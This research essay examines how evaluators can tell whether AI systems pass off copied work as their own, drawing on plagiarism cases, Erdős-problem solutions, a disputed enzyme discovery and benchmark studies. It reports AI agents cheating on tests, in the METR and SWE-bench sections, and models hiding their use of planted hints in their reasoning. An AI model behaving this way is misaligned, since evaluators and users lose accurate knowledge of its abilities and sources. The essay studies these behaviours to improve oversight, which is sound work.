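Some matches are much stronger evidence than others. In the *Feist* case, Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published a directory with about 7,700 listings. Feist, a publisher of directories for wider areas, used listings from it after Rural refused to license them. Feist's employees checked 4,935 of them and often added street addresses, but 1,309 listings in Feist's directory were still identical to Rural's. Four of those were for people Rural had invented to detect copying.

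The other 1,305 matches alone are weak evidence of copying, because two companies that each surveyed the same town honestly would list the same names and numbers. But no honest survey would turn up four people Rural had made up. Accidental mistakes can also reveal copying. A question usually has one correct answer and many wrong ones, so two authors working separately are much more likely to agree when they are right than when they are wrong. If two essays on *Hamlet* give the same incorrect date for the same performance, one probably drew on the other, or both drew on a third work.

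The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless reversed Rural's lower-court victory. As O'Connor explained, facts are not original to whoever collects them, and others may copy them. Rural had good evidence that Feist had copied its listings, but copyright did not forbid that kind of copying. An evaluator needs a similar rule about what the agent may take, because she can prove that it borrowed something and still not know whether the user would mind.

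A developer who controls the agent's library could plant false details in it, as Rural did. The evaluator could then look for a short list of planted details instead of searching every book, which would partly make up for the missing pointer. This method would expose an agent that copied details without checking them, but not one that took only an interpretation. It would also put errors into honest essays that used the library as the developer intended.

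Long passages with identical wording are also strong evidence. Suppose, generously, that when two people writing on the same subject have just used the same words, they choose the same next word half the time. They will then agree on the next ten words about once in a thousand cases, and on the next forty about once in a trillion. A million pairs of passages that start alike would therefore produce nearly a thousand ten-word matches by chance, but almost certainly no forty-word match. The evaluator still has to exclude common sources, as Hand did, because two essays may share forty words by quoting the same speech from the play.

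Even when an AI's output exactly matches a document, its source may be uncertain. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that a language model may be able to finish a text word for word even though that text was not in its training data under the usual definitions, which look for overlapping stretches of text. For the Llama 3 models, for example, the test was an overlap of eight tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One possible explanation is that the training data contained slightly altered versions of the text that the definition did not count. The model would then have borrowed from those versions rather than from the document the evaluator was checking.

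*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test of whether a developer trained a language model on a particular text. The tester gives the model the beginning of the text, has it write many continuations, and measures how closely they match the real one. The match should be closer if the text was in the training data. The test uses only the model's outputs, but it requires many of them, and the evaluator must already suspect a particular source. A positive result would show only that the text was probably in the training data, not whether the model used it for the essay in question.

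Finding no shared errors or long matches is weaker evidence of honest work when the agent is better at disguising its copying. Suppose again that one essay in ten is a copy, and that honest essays never contain these traces. If the agent copies carelessly and leaves a trace 95% of the time, an essay without traces has only about a 0.6% chance of being a copy. But if training has taught the agent to rewrite its sources so that only 5% of copies contain a trace, that chance is 9.5%, almost the same as the 10% the evaluator started with.

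## Do AI systems present borrowed work as new?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported several cases in which an AI system's apparently new work matched something older. A match alone doesn't show how the system produced the work. One possibility is *deliberate concealment*, in which the system disguised its use of a source it could have named. Another is *unnoticed recall*, in which the system reproduced something it absorbed in training, with nothing in its working to mark the material as someone else's. Owen believed that unnoticed recall had happened to George Harrison. A third is *independent rediscovery*, in which the system reached the result again without drawing on the earlier version, like Hand's imaginary second author of Keats's ode.

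Christiano's plagiarist, which has the source at hand and rewords it, is closest to deliberate concealment, whether or not it intends to deceive. Unlike an agent that recalls something without realizing it, the plagiarist could name its source if asked.

### Research ideas written by AI

In a 2024 study, Si and colleagues gave expert reviewers a shuffled mix of research proposals by people and by a language model, and the reviewers judged the model's to be more novel. Gupta and Pruthi, who also ran the detection tests described earlier, instead told 13 experts to presume plagiarism and search for the source.

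AI wrote all 50 documents in Gupta and Pruthi's study. They generated 36 by running Si and colleagues' program, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on topics the experts had named as their own fields. Four more were proposals Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes complete research papers. The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original work, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A score of 4 meant a large part of the method came from two or three earlier works without credit.

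When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed. These source authors confirmed serious borrowing in 12 of the 50 documents (24%), seven with a score of 5 and five with a score of 4. Another six documents scored 4 or 5 but went unconfirmed because the source authors were unreachable. Counting those would raise the share to 36%.

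Authors may be quick to see their own work in someone else's, but the published scores imply that these authors cleared six documents the experts had accused, a third of the 18 they replied about. If they had cleared the unconfirmed cases at the same rate, the overall share would be about 32%.

Software found almost none of this borrowing. Turnitin did not identify the source in any of the 12 confirmed cases. OpenScholar, asked for related work, listed four or five papers for each document and included the true source only once. If 24% of such documents are derivative and a search finds the source in one case out of twelve, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of borrowing only to about 22%.

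The program that wrote the proposals also checked them by searching Semantic Scholar and having Claude compare each proposal with the ten most similar papers it found. This check discarded only about 1% of proposals, and the documents with a score of 5 had all passed a check of this kind.

The instruction to search probably helped the human reviewers. The proposal that renamed a matrix a "resonance graph" was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", one of the four published examples. Si and colleagues' reviewers had not noticed that it matched earlier work, but Gupta and Pruthi's experts traced it to a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues, who agreed that it copied their method.

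The two studies used different reviewers and mostly different documents, so this is not a controlled comparison. A cleaner experiment would give the same proposals to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and tell only one group to look for copying. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that their instruction may also have encouraged experts to find copying that was not there, so they wrote to the source authors.

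A more serious limitation is that the experts examined no human proposals. Many honest human papers combine methods from two or three earlier ones, so without a comparison it is hard to know how unusual a score of 4 is. The seven documents that scored 5 are stronger evidence, because two complete methods rarely match step by step by chance.

Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the renamed matrix could be adversarial behaviour, meaning the model had learned to disguise existing work. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused when they openly asked it to plagiarise papers for their detection tests, so they had to use GPT-4o instead. The same Claude model wrote the 36 fresh proposals, and the source authors confirmed that seven were derivative. It may have refused an open request and then copied covertly, but a simpler explanation is that it built its "new" ideas from papers it had read and described them in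 its own words.

The program's design could have favoured such ideas without the model intending it. The program first retrieved relevant papers, so the model may have been given some of the sources. It then generated 500 ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates, and put the remaining proposals through a tournament of pairwise comparisons. A method good enough for a published paper would tend to do well in it. The final check removed only the borrowings it detected. Christiano's example has the same structure, but the selection happens during training.

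The study therefore provides evidence that AI systems, at least those of 2024, borrow without giving credit. It does not show how much of the borrowing came from retrieved papers and how much from memory, because the scores measure only similarity to earlier work.

### Open problems with published answers

Cases in mathematics are clearer because a problem is stated precisely, and a published solution either answers it or does not. Many involve conjectures that Paul Erdős left unproved in his more than 1,500 papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects these on a website and marks each as open or solved. At the end of October 2025, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open.

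In practice, calling a mathematical problem "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. An answer to an "open" problem may therefore be new, or it may have been in a journal for decades.

That ambiguity caused public embarrassment in October 2025. Sawhney and Sellke's section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes using GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. Sellke had announced the ten as problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder points out that this made it sound as though the model had produced the proofs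 itself. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references that solved the problems, and Weil deleted it.

GPT-5 concealed nothing in this episode, though people sometimes cite it as a case of an AI system passing off old work as new. The model delivered the references as its result, and the credit to the original authors disappeared only when a person summarised it. In terms of Christiano's example, the model supplied the pointers that human searchers had been unable to find.

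A few weeks later, a team led by Google DeepMind ran a larger test, reported in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). The team gave an AI agent called Aletheia all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia checks its own proofs, and 212 of its answers passed. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of those 63 answered a reading of the problem that Erdős could not have meant. The remaining 13 divide as follows.

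| What Aletheia produced | Problems | Earlier solution known? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own solution to the whole problem | 2 | None found |
| Its own solution to one part | 3 | None found |
| Its own solution | 3 | Yes, people found it afterwards |
| A reference to a published solution | 5 | Yes, Aletheia cited it |

Eight of the 13 answers therefore had precedents, but Aletheia itself disclosed the precedent in five cases. It offered its own argument for the remaining eight problems, and people later found earlier solutions to three of them. That rate of three in eight is the one that matters for the plagiarism example, though the sample is tiny. It may also understate the overlap, because Feng and colleagues describe their count of new results as an upper bound and think it highly plausible that people had found the other solutions before but hadn't bothered to publish them.

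Checking for earlier solutions was the longest and hardest part of the project, harder than checking the proofs. At one point the team counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as they and outside experts searched the literature. Software that formally verifies proofs could not have helped, because a copied proof is just as valid as an original one.

Feng and colleagues call the three cases with overlooked precedents "independent rediscovery", based on the log of Aletheia's reasoning, which they read to confirm that it had not taken the solutions directly from the literature. This is good evidence against deliberate concealment but weaker evidence against unnoticed recall. The team acknowledges this, warning that Aletheia may have absorbed the solutions in training, either directly or through other texts that used them, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

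Recall is a more likely explanation for some problems than for others. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Competition questions circulate widely with worked solutions, so a model could easily have trained on several copies. The answer to problem 1089 was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors did not seem to realise that they had settled one of Erdős's questions. A model is less likely to have retained such a remark and connected it with the problem.

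Two other AI systems working together, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, later found the same counterexample to problem 397. All of the systems may have learned from the same competition material, but the counterexample is also simple, and capable solvers tend to find the same simple answers.

For some AI solutions, a determined search has found no precedent. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes what it calls the first Erdős problem recognised as solved autonomously by an AI system with no earlier solution known. A contributor called KoishiChan, who had often found precedents for other claimed AI solutions, found none for this one. The mathematician Terence Tao vouched that the AI systems had worked autonomously, after some people wrongly thought that the proof relied on a person's observation.

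Even so, the proof appears to borrow ideas. Kevin Barreto, who helped produce the result and is one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that it closely follows earlier human arguments, and the team thinks work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance inspired it. Nature's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* reports that AI systems in general still mostly rehash techniques they absorbed from the literature. As with Christiano's borrowed ideas, whether this matters depends on what the user wanted. The proof is enough for someone who wanted Problem 728 solved, but a claim that the system had invented a new method would need different evidence.

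### How a source gets into a model's weights

Unnoticed recall is possible because of how language models learn. A model contains billions of numbers called *weights*. During training, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After training on an enormous amount of text, the weights reflect general patterns such as grammar and the usual structure of a proof. They can also reflect particular passages, especially those that appeared many times.

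Small differences in the probability a model gives each token compound over a long passage. If a model gives each correct next token in a 100-token passage a probability of 0.9 and picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it will reproduce the passage about once in 38,000 attempts. At 0.99 per token, it will do so about 37% of the time. A passage can therefore go from almost never appearing word for word to appearing often, without the model storing a separate copy of it.

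The weights contain no separate record of where each adjustment came from. The model can name a theorem's author if it has learned to connect the two, but that connection is one more pattern in the text, and the model may learn it badly or not at all.

Aletheia's solution to problem 652 contains what looks like an imperfect memory of this kind. The proof depends on a theorem by Pach and Sharir about how often a set of points can lie on a set of curves. Aletheia cited it as Theorem 2.1 of a 1992 paper, but Feng and colleagues could not find any such result. They found a similar theorem in a 1998 paper by the same two mathematicians. It bounds the number of times that m points can lie on n curves by a constant multiple of

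m^(k/(2k−1)) × n^((2k−2)/(2k−1)) + m + n,

where k is the number of points needed to narrow the choice down to a few curves. Two points determine a straight line, so k = 2 for lines and both exponents are 2/3. A circle needs three points, so k = 3 and the exponents are 3/5 and 4/5. The problem called for circles, but Aletheia used the exponents for k = 2. It had the right authors and almost the right theorem, with the wrong paper and the wrong case. The argument still worked once the team corrected the numbers.

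In this instance Aletheia at least tried to give credit, but a model can also recall content without any sign that it has a source. Gupta and Pruthi mention research that found substantial word-for-word matches with web pages in AI-written poetry, which readers struggle to tell from human poems. In their own detection tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet spotted almost none of the copies from memory. It may never have trained on some of the papers, but the result suggests that asking a model whether an idea is someone else's is unreliable.

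Recall from weights also makes the evaluator's task harder. In Christiano's example, the agent has a library, and an evaluator could in principle find out which book it opened. An agent that relies on its weights doesn't open a book, and its source could be anything it trained on. Tools that trace an output to its training text can help with exact matches, but a reworded idea is much harder to trace.

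### The dispute over an enzyme

In September 2026, a disagreement arose over a discovery in biology, and this time the possible source was unpublished. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an odd repeating pattern in DNA and later turned into a tool for editing genes.

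Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of the model worked for 21 hours. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that they found more than 200,000 of the enzymes, chose about 3,500 for further analysis and narrowed those to 20. One copy noticed a long series of repeats beside an enzyme gene in viruses that infect bacteria. It then searched the literature for earlier descriptions and passed the candidate to the scientists. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase.

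Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026), reprinted from The New York Times, gives his account. He came across the enzymes in 2022, and his group nicknamed them "jumbotrons" after jumbo phages, the unusually large viruses that carry them. The group had not published its findings, but it had used Claude for about three years to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and a paper on the enzymes.

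Mestre also pointed out that Anthropic's agents had used the same data as his group, from a 2022 experiment that recorded the viral RNA in a microbe infected with jumbo phages. The agents had retrieved the data and used it to show that the repeats produce large amounts of RNA. His group had analysed it a year earlier and shared the unpublished results with Claude. He doubted that the agents could have found such a rare system so quickly without help.

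Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system. It said Claude was not trained on any user transcripts and the company's molecular biology team had no access to them. In the company's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say the session transcripts show Claude identifying the system by reading the DNA and recognising the unusual repeats. They link this ability to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

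The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggested. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed as new only the finding that the repeats beside it are part of a system. Mestre says his group knew about those repeats more than a year before. The New York Times reviewed messages and other records from his research, which seemed to show that Claude had been extensively involved. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in California, said that he and others had been discussing the systems with Mestre for years. So Mestre probably knew about the system first. That would make Anthropic's result less novel, but it would not settle where the result came from, which Mestre considers the more important question.

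Mestre told CNN in an email, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, "I am not claiming that Anthropic deliberately took our work." He suggests that information about his work may have reached the model through training, which would be unnoticed recall. He considers it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

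Some circumstantial evidence supports the second explanation. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes to start from and have not published their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that the report's lead author used to work in the lab of Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR gene editing. He considers four of the six authors senior experts in the field. People with that background could choose promising examples without having heard of Mestre's work. If the scientists had heard of it, the borrowed idea could have entered through their instructions, and even a perfect record of Claude's training data would not show that.

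Independent rediscovery could also explain the known similarities. The repeats exist in the viruses' DNA, and anyone who examines the right stretch can find them. The choice of dataset is somewhat stronger evidence of copying, but researchers who want to know whether jumbo phages produce a certain RNA have good reason to use an experiment that measured it. Mestre concedes that coincidences happen and that "everyone in the field is doing more or less the same things". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

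The session transcripts are some evidence of rediscovery. They can show that an agent examined the DNA before it reported the repeats, but not whether something in its training had made it more likely to look closely at that stretch. A model with a general ability to notice repeated DNA would also have that ability whether or not it had learned from Mestre's drafts.

A patent application is another possible source. ReNegade Therapeutics, a company Mestre once consulted for, filed one in 2023 covering a number of reverse transcriptases, including the ones he had found. Patent applications usually become public about 18 months after filing, so a model could have trained on this one without access to anybody's conversations. That might explain some familiarity with the enzymes, but it would explain the repeats only if the application described them, and Mestre's group may not have identified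 the repeats until after 2023.

Publishing the prompts would help show how much direction the agents received. To test the training explanation, an outside investigator would need to search the training data for Mestre's drafts and for anything others had written about his unpublished work.

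## What if the hidden source is an answer key or a hint?

The dispute over the enzyme was partly about what Claude can do unaided, which is also what tests of ability are meant to measure. When the right answer is a number or a few lines of code, an agent that works it out and an agent that copies it can submit the same string. As with a known proof, an agent that looked the answer up has not shown that it can solve new problems.

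### One model, three scores

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test had over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same testing software, and the result depended heavily on how it counted the cheating attempts.

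| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solving it honestly three times, cheating four times and failing three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50%.

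Each rule is a guess about what the model would have done without cheating. The strictest rule assumes that it would always have failed, and the most generous assumes that it would always have succeeded. Discarding the attempts assumes that it would have done about as well as it did in the others, which is too optimistic if models cheat mainly when they are stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval.

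METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The second case closely resembles Christiano's example, with an answer key in place of an essay. An agent can also exploit a bug without copying anything, so the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours does not measure copying alone.

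METR had access to the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, but has not explained how it detected the cheating. Any cheating METR missed would have counted as honest success, so even the 11.3-hour estimate could be too high. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### The fix in the repository's history

In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, discovered that some agents could read the answers. The benchmark has 500 problems taken from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. An agent receives a project's code and a description of a bug and has to write a fix, which automated tests then check.

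The projects' developers fixed these bugs long ago. Software projects usually keep a history of every change, and each entry is called a *commit*. SWE-bench was meant to hide the commits made after each bug report, but some remained visible, so an agent that searched the history could copy the developers' fix. In one run, the agent wrote that the bug had already been fixed in a later version of the software and that it needed to apply the same fix.

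The SWE-bench team said the leak had affected only a tiny fraction of runs, mostly by recent models, though its first estimate came from a quick search. The team had published the logs of submitted runs, so outsiders could check. The effect was larger for at least one model, IQuest-Coder-V1. Its agents had searched the commit history in 24.4% of runs, and its reported score of 81.4% was corrected to 76.2%.

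In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, looked for similar cases in its own records. It uses the term *solution contamination* for cases where an agent uses information that would not be available in the situation the test imitates. An AI tool searched the logs, and people checked the cases of successful cheating it found. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 viewed later commits in some runs, but never the official fix for the bug it was asked to fix. OpenAI's o3 found newer versions of the code online and used them to solve two of 498 problems. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 used published solutions three times and o3 once. CAISI cautions that the tool may have missed other cases.

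A later audit found far more copying. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning setting on SWE-bench Pro, a related test. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the accepted fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the commit history. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved a fix instead of working one out.

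Cursor then removed the commit history, blocked internet access except for downloading software packages, and reran the test. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

These results show that an agent may copy an answer it could have worked out. If 63% of the successes in Opus 4.8's 87.1% score were copies, it got about 55% of the available marks by copying and the other 32% honestly. METR's usual rule, which counts copies as failures, would therefore have given it a score of 32%. But it scored 73% when it could not look the fixes up, which suggests that it could solve about three quarters of the problems on which it had copied successfully. The rule would have underestimated its ability by about 41 points, while ignoring the copying would have overestimated it by 14.

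Running the test again without the source is better than either rule because the evaluator no longer has to guess what the agent would have done. The measure is imperfect because blocking the internet may also remove documentation that a programmer would normally consult. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that agents tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Cursor also prefers its own benchmark to these public ones, but in the audit its own model had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro.

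SWE-bench has since removed later commits from its test environments, and cleaned them up further in early 2026. Cursor had been using copies from before the repair. In November 2025, the SWE-bench team also published a post on detecting cheating by comparing agents' solutions with the true fixes. An agent can match the true fix without cheating, though, because many bugs have a short, obvious fix that two competent programmers would write the same way.

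CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline. It acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its instructions did not forbid agents from looking up Cybench solutions, and it has since clarified its rules. Without such a rule, an agent had little reason to think that searching was wrong. A programmer who wants a bug fixed would rather hear that someone has already fixed it than have an agent spend hours working out the same fix.

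An agent may also have memorized the answer. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some of the problems. A model that has memorized a fix may still recall it after the fix is removed from the test environment, so even then its score may partly reflect recall.

### Planting a hint

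In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model that had used a hint acknowledged it in its chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning that made models rely on hints more often to earn reward. Young reports that the models then mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. We would expect roughly this result from Christiano's example, since the training rewarded models for using the source and did not require them to name it.

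To find out whether a model has used a hint, researchers ask it the same question twice. Young's own version of the experiment works as follows:

1. The model answers the question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. If it switches to that option, the experimenter counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. A judge, which is another AI model, reads the chain of thought in those cases and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

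The wrong option can reveal copying, as the four invented people in Rural's telephone directory did, because a model is unlikely to arrive at it by chance.

Chance can still account for some cases. Suppose a model would change its answer on 6% of questions if asked again, and a third of those changes land on the hinted option. The experimenter would then wrongly attribute 2% of all answers to the hint. In Young's experiment, hints appeared to influence 10,276 of 35,856 answers, or about 29%, so on these assumptions about 7% of the apparent cases would be due to chance. The model would be right not to mention the hint in those cases, because the hint didn't affect its answer.

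The comparison also misses some uses of a hint. If a model works out an answer and then checks it against the hint, it has used a source, but its answer may not change.

Young tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. According to the judge, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases where it influenced their answer. The rate ranged by model from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often than smaller ones. The rate also varied widely by type of hint.

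| What the hint claims | How often models acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The sixth kind of hint, which moved the target option to the top of the list, influenced too few answers for a useful comparison. Models acknowledged social pressure least often, and answer keys and graders more often. Young had instead expected them to acknowledge subtle hints, such as the attached data, less often than obvious ones. A stolen answer key may be unusual enough for a model to mention, while an expert's opinion is easy to treat as ordinary background knowledge. Even so, the models used the stolen key without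 acknowledging it about a fifth of the time.

Young retested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, almost twice the 39% in Anthropic's experiment. But Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed, so these rates are not good evidence that models have become more honest since 2025. The judging method also affects the rates. A second method, which looked for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three AI models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 98.9% and 68.3%.

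An evaluator who read only the final answers in Young's study would usually not have learned about the hint. In a rough count based on keywords, models mentioned it in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of chains of thought and in none of its answers. The prompt only told models to select one option, so they may have left the hint out because nobody had asked for an explanation, though Young suggests that they systematically suppress the acknowledgement.

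### Hints that arrive through tools

The agent in Christiano's example finds its source in a library, whereas Young's models found the hint in the question itself. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. Their hints were about the user's preferences, not the answer to a test question. For example, a model might see signs that the user was liberal or conservative, then have to write about a county board's vote on resettling refugees. The hint was in the user's message in some runs, while in others a tool returned the same text, as it would if an agent had searched the user's email.

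Gema and colleagues required more than a passing mention of the preference. The model had to state in its chain of thought that it was tailoring its answer to that preference. All 15 models, again with downloadable weights, did this less often when the hint came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models were also less open when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as an email chain, than when a summary stated it.

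They also calculated how often a model followed a hint without saying so:

unacknowledged use = share of answers that follow the hint × (1 − share of those that acknowledge it).

If a model follows the hint in half of its answers and acknowledges it in 60% of those, it follows the hint without acknowledging it in 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of all answers. In every model, this rate was higher when the hint appeared in a tool result than when it appeared in a user message.

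It is harder to tell whether a model used the hint in this experiment, because each topic has only two sides and an answer can easily match the user's preference by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by including only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the hint. But if models paid less attention to tool results, more of the remaining matches with hints placed there would be coincidences, which could explain part of the gap.

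Telling the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap for only seven of the 15 models. In the Qwen 3.5 family, the gap narrowed mostly because the models became less open about hints in the user's message, not because they became more open about tools.

These findings are discouraging for anyone hoping agents will volunteer their sources, because agents get much of their information through tools. Neither 2026 experiment tested closed models such as Claude or the main GPT series, which might behave differently.

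### Knowing what to look for

The researchers in these experiments could measure copying because they knew the source. Young and Gema and colleagues had planted the hints themselves. Cursor and CAISI had the official fixes and logs of the files and web pages the agents had opened. CAISI's AI reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solutions. Similarly, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected far more plagiarism when Gupta and Pruthi supplied the original paper.

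An evaluator who receives an essay on *Hamlet* usually has no such pointer. She could try an experiment like Young's by taking a book out of the library and asking the agent to write the essay again, but she would have to know which book to remove. Removing all the books would show how well the agent writes without them, but the user wanted it to use the library as material, so an honest essay would change too.

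She could narrow the search by removing half the library at a time. If the agent copied the same book in the same way whenever it was available, she could find that book among ten million in about 24 rounds. This might work for investigating a single essay, but it would be a lot of work to repeat for every essay in training. Real agents also vary their essays from one run to the next, so a change would not prove that the missing book had mattered. And the evaluator can only remove sources that she controls, so if the agent remembers the essay from its training, it could still produce the same copy with an empty library.

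## Can an agent be rewarded for naming its sources?

An agent that has copied a book could simply tell the evaluator which one. Christiano's proposal was that the agent return a *report* z along with its output y, and that the evaluator use z to judge y. For an essay, the report would be an annotated list of sources, showing which works the agent drew on and what it took from each. Since naming the source counts against a copied essay, the developer would have to reward the report as well as the essay, and the total reward would be

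B + λ·Info.

Info measures how informative the report is, and λ is a weight that the developer chooses. The larger λ is, the more the report counts compared with the evaluator's opinion of the essay.

### A bonus for disclosure

Suppose B runs from 0 to 1 and the agent's own essay earns 0.6. The essay has no sources to disclose, so its Info is 0. A disguised copy of a better essay earns 0.9 if the agent hides the source, and its Info is also 0. If the agent names the source, the evaluator gives the copy only 0.2, but Info rises to 1.

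With λ at 0.5, the disclosed copy earns 0.7 in total and the hidden copy still earns 0.9, so the agent does best by hiding its source. Disclosing becomes the better choice once λ passes 0.7, and at λ = 1 the disclosed copy earns 1.2. The original essay earns 0.6 whatever λ is, so it is never the best choice. A big enough bonus makes the agent admit to copying, but no bonus of this kind makes it stop, because only an agent that has copied has anything to disclose. Grace's scheme for paying informants has the same weakness when the informant also chooses the work.

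Christiano suggested solving this problem by rewarding the agent for a full account of its sources, whatever that account contains. An honest statement that the essay has no sources would then earn an Info of 1, as would an honest list of sources.

| What the agent hands in | Reward if only disclosures count | Reward if any full account counts |
|---|---|---|
| Original essay, nothing to disclose | 0.6 | 0.6 + λ |
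| Copy with its source hidden | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Copy with its source disclosed | 0.2 + λ | 0.2 + λ |

Under the second rule, original work always beats the disclosed copy, and it beats the hidden copy once λ exceeds 0.3. But that threshold assumes the hidden copy earns only 0.9, which requires the evaluator to see that its report is incomplete. A plagiarist's blank list looks the same as an honest author's. If the evaluator accepts both, the hidden copy earns 0.9 + λ and wins however large λ is. To apply the rule, she has to tell whether an author had nothing to disclose or withheld something, which is the judgement she wanted the report to help her make.

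### Paying for each explanation once

Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, proposes a different fix. The evaluator would score each essay before reading its report, but after reading all the earlier ones. Info would count only what she could not have worked out from the earlier reports.

With the same numbers, the first disguised copy would earn 0.9 + λ, because she scores it before learning where it came from. If she learned from the report to recognise that disguise, the next copy of the same kind would earn 0.2 and no bonus, and original work would earn more, at 0.6. The agent also has no reason to withhold the first report to protect later copies, because training treats each essay as a separate episode and doesn't reward the agent in one episode for what it gains in another.

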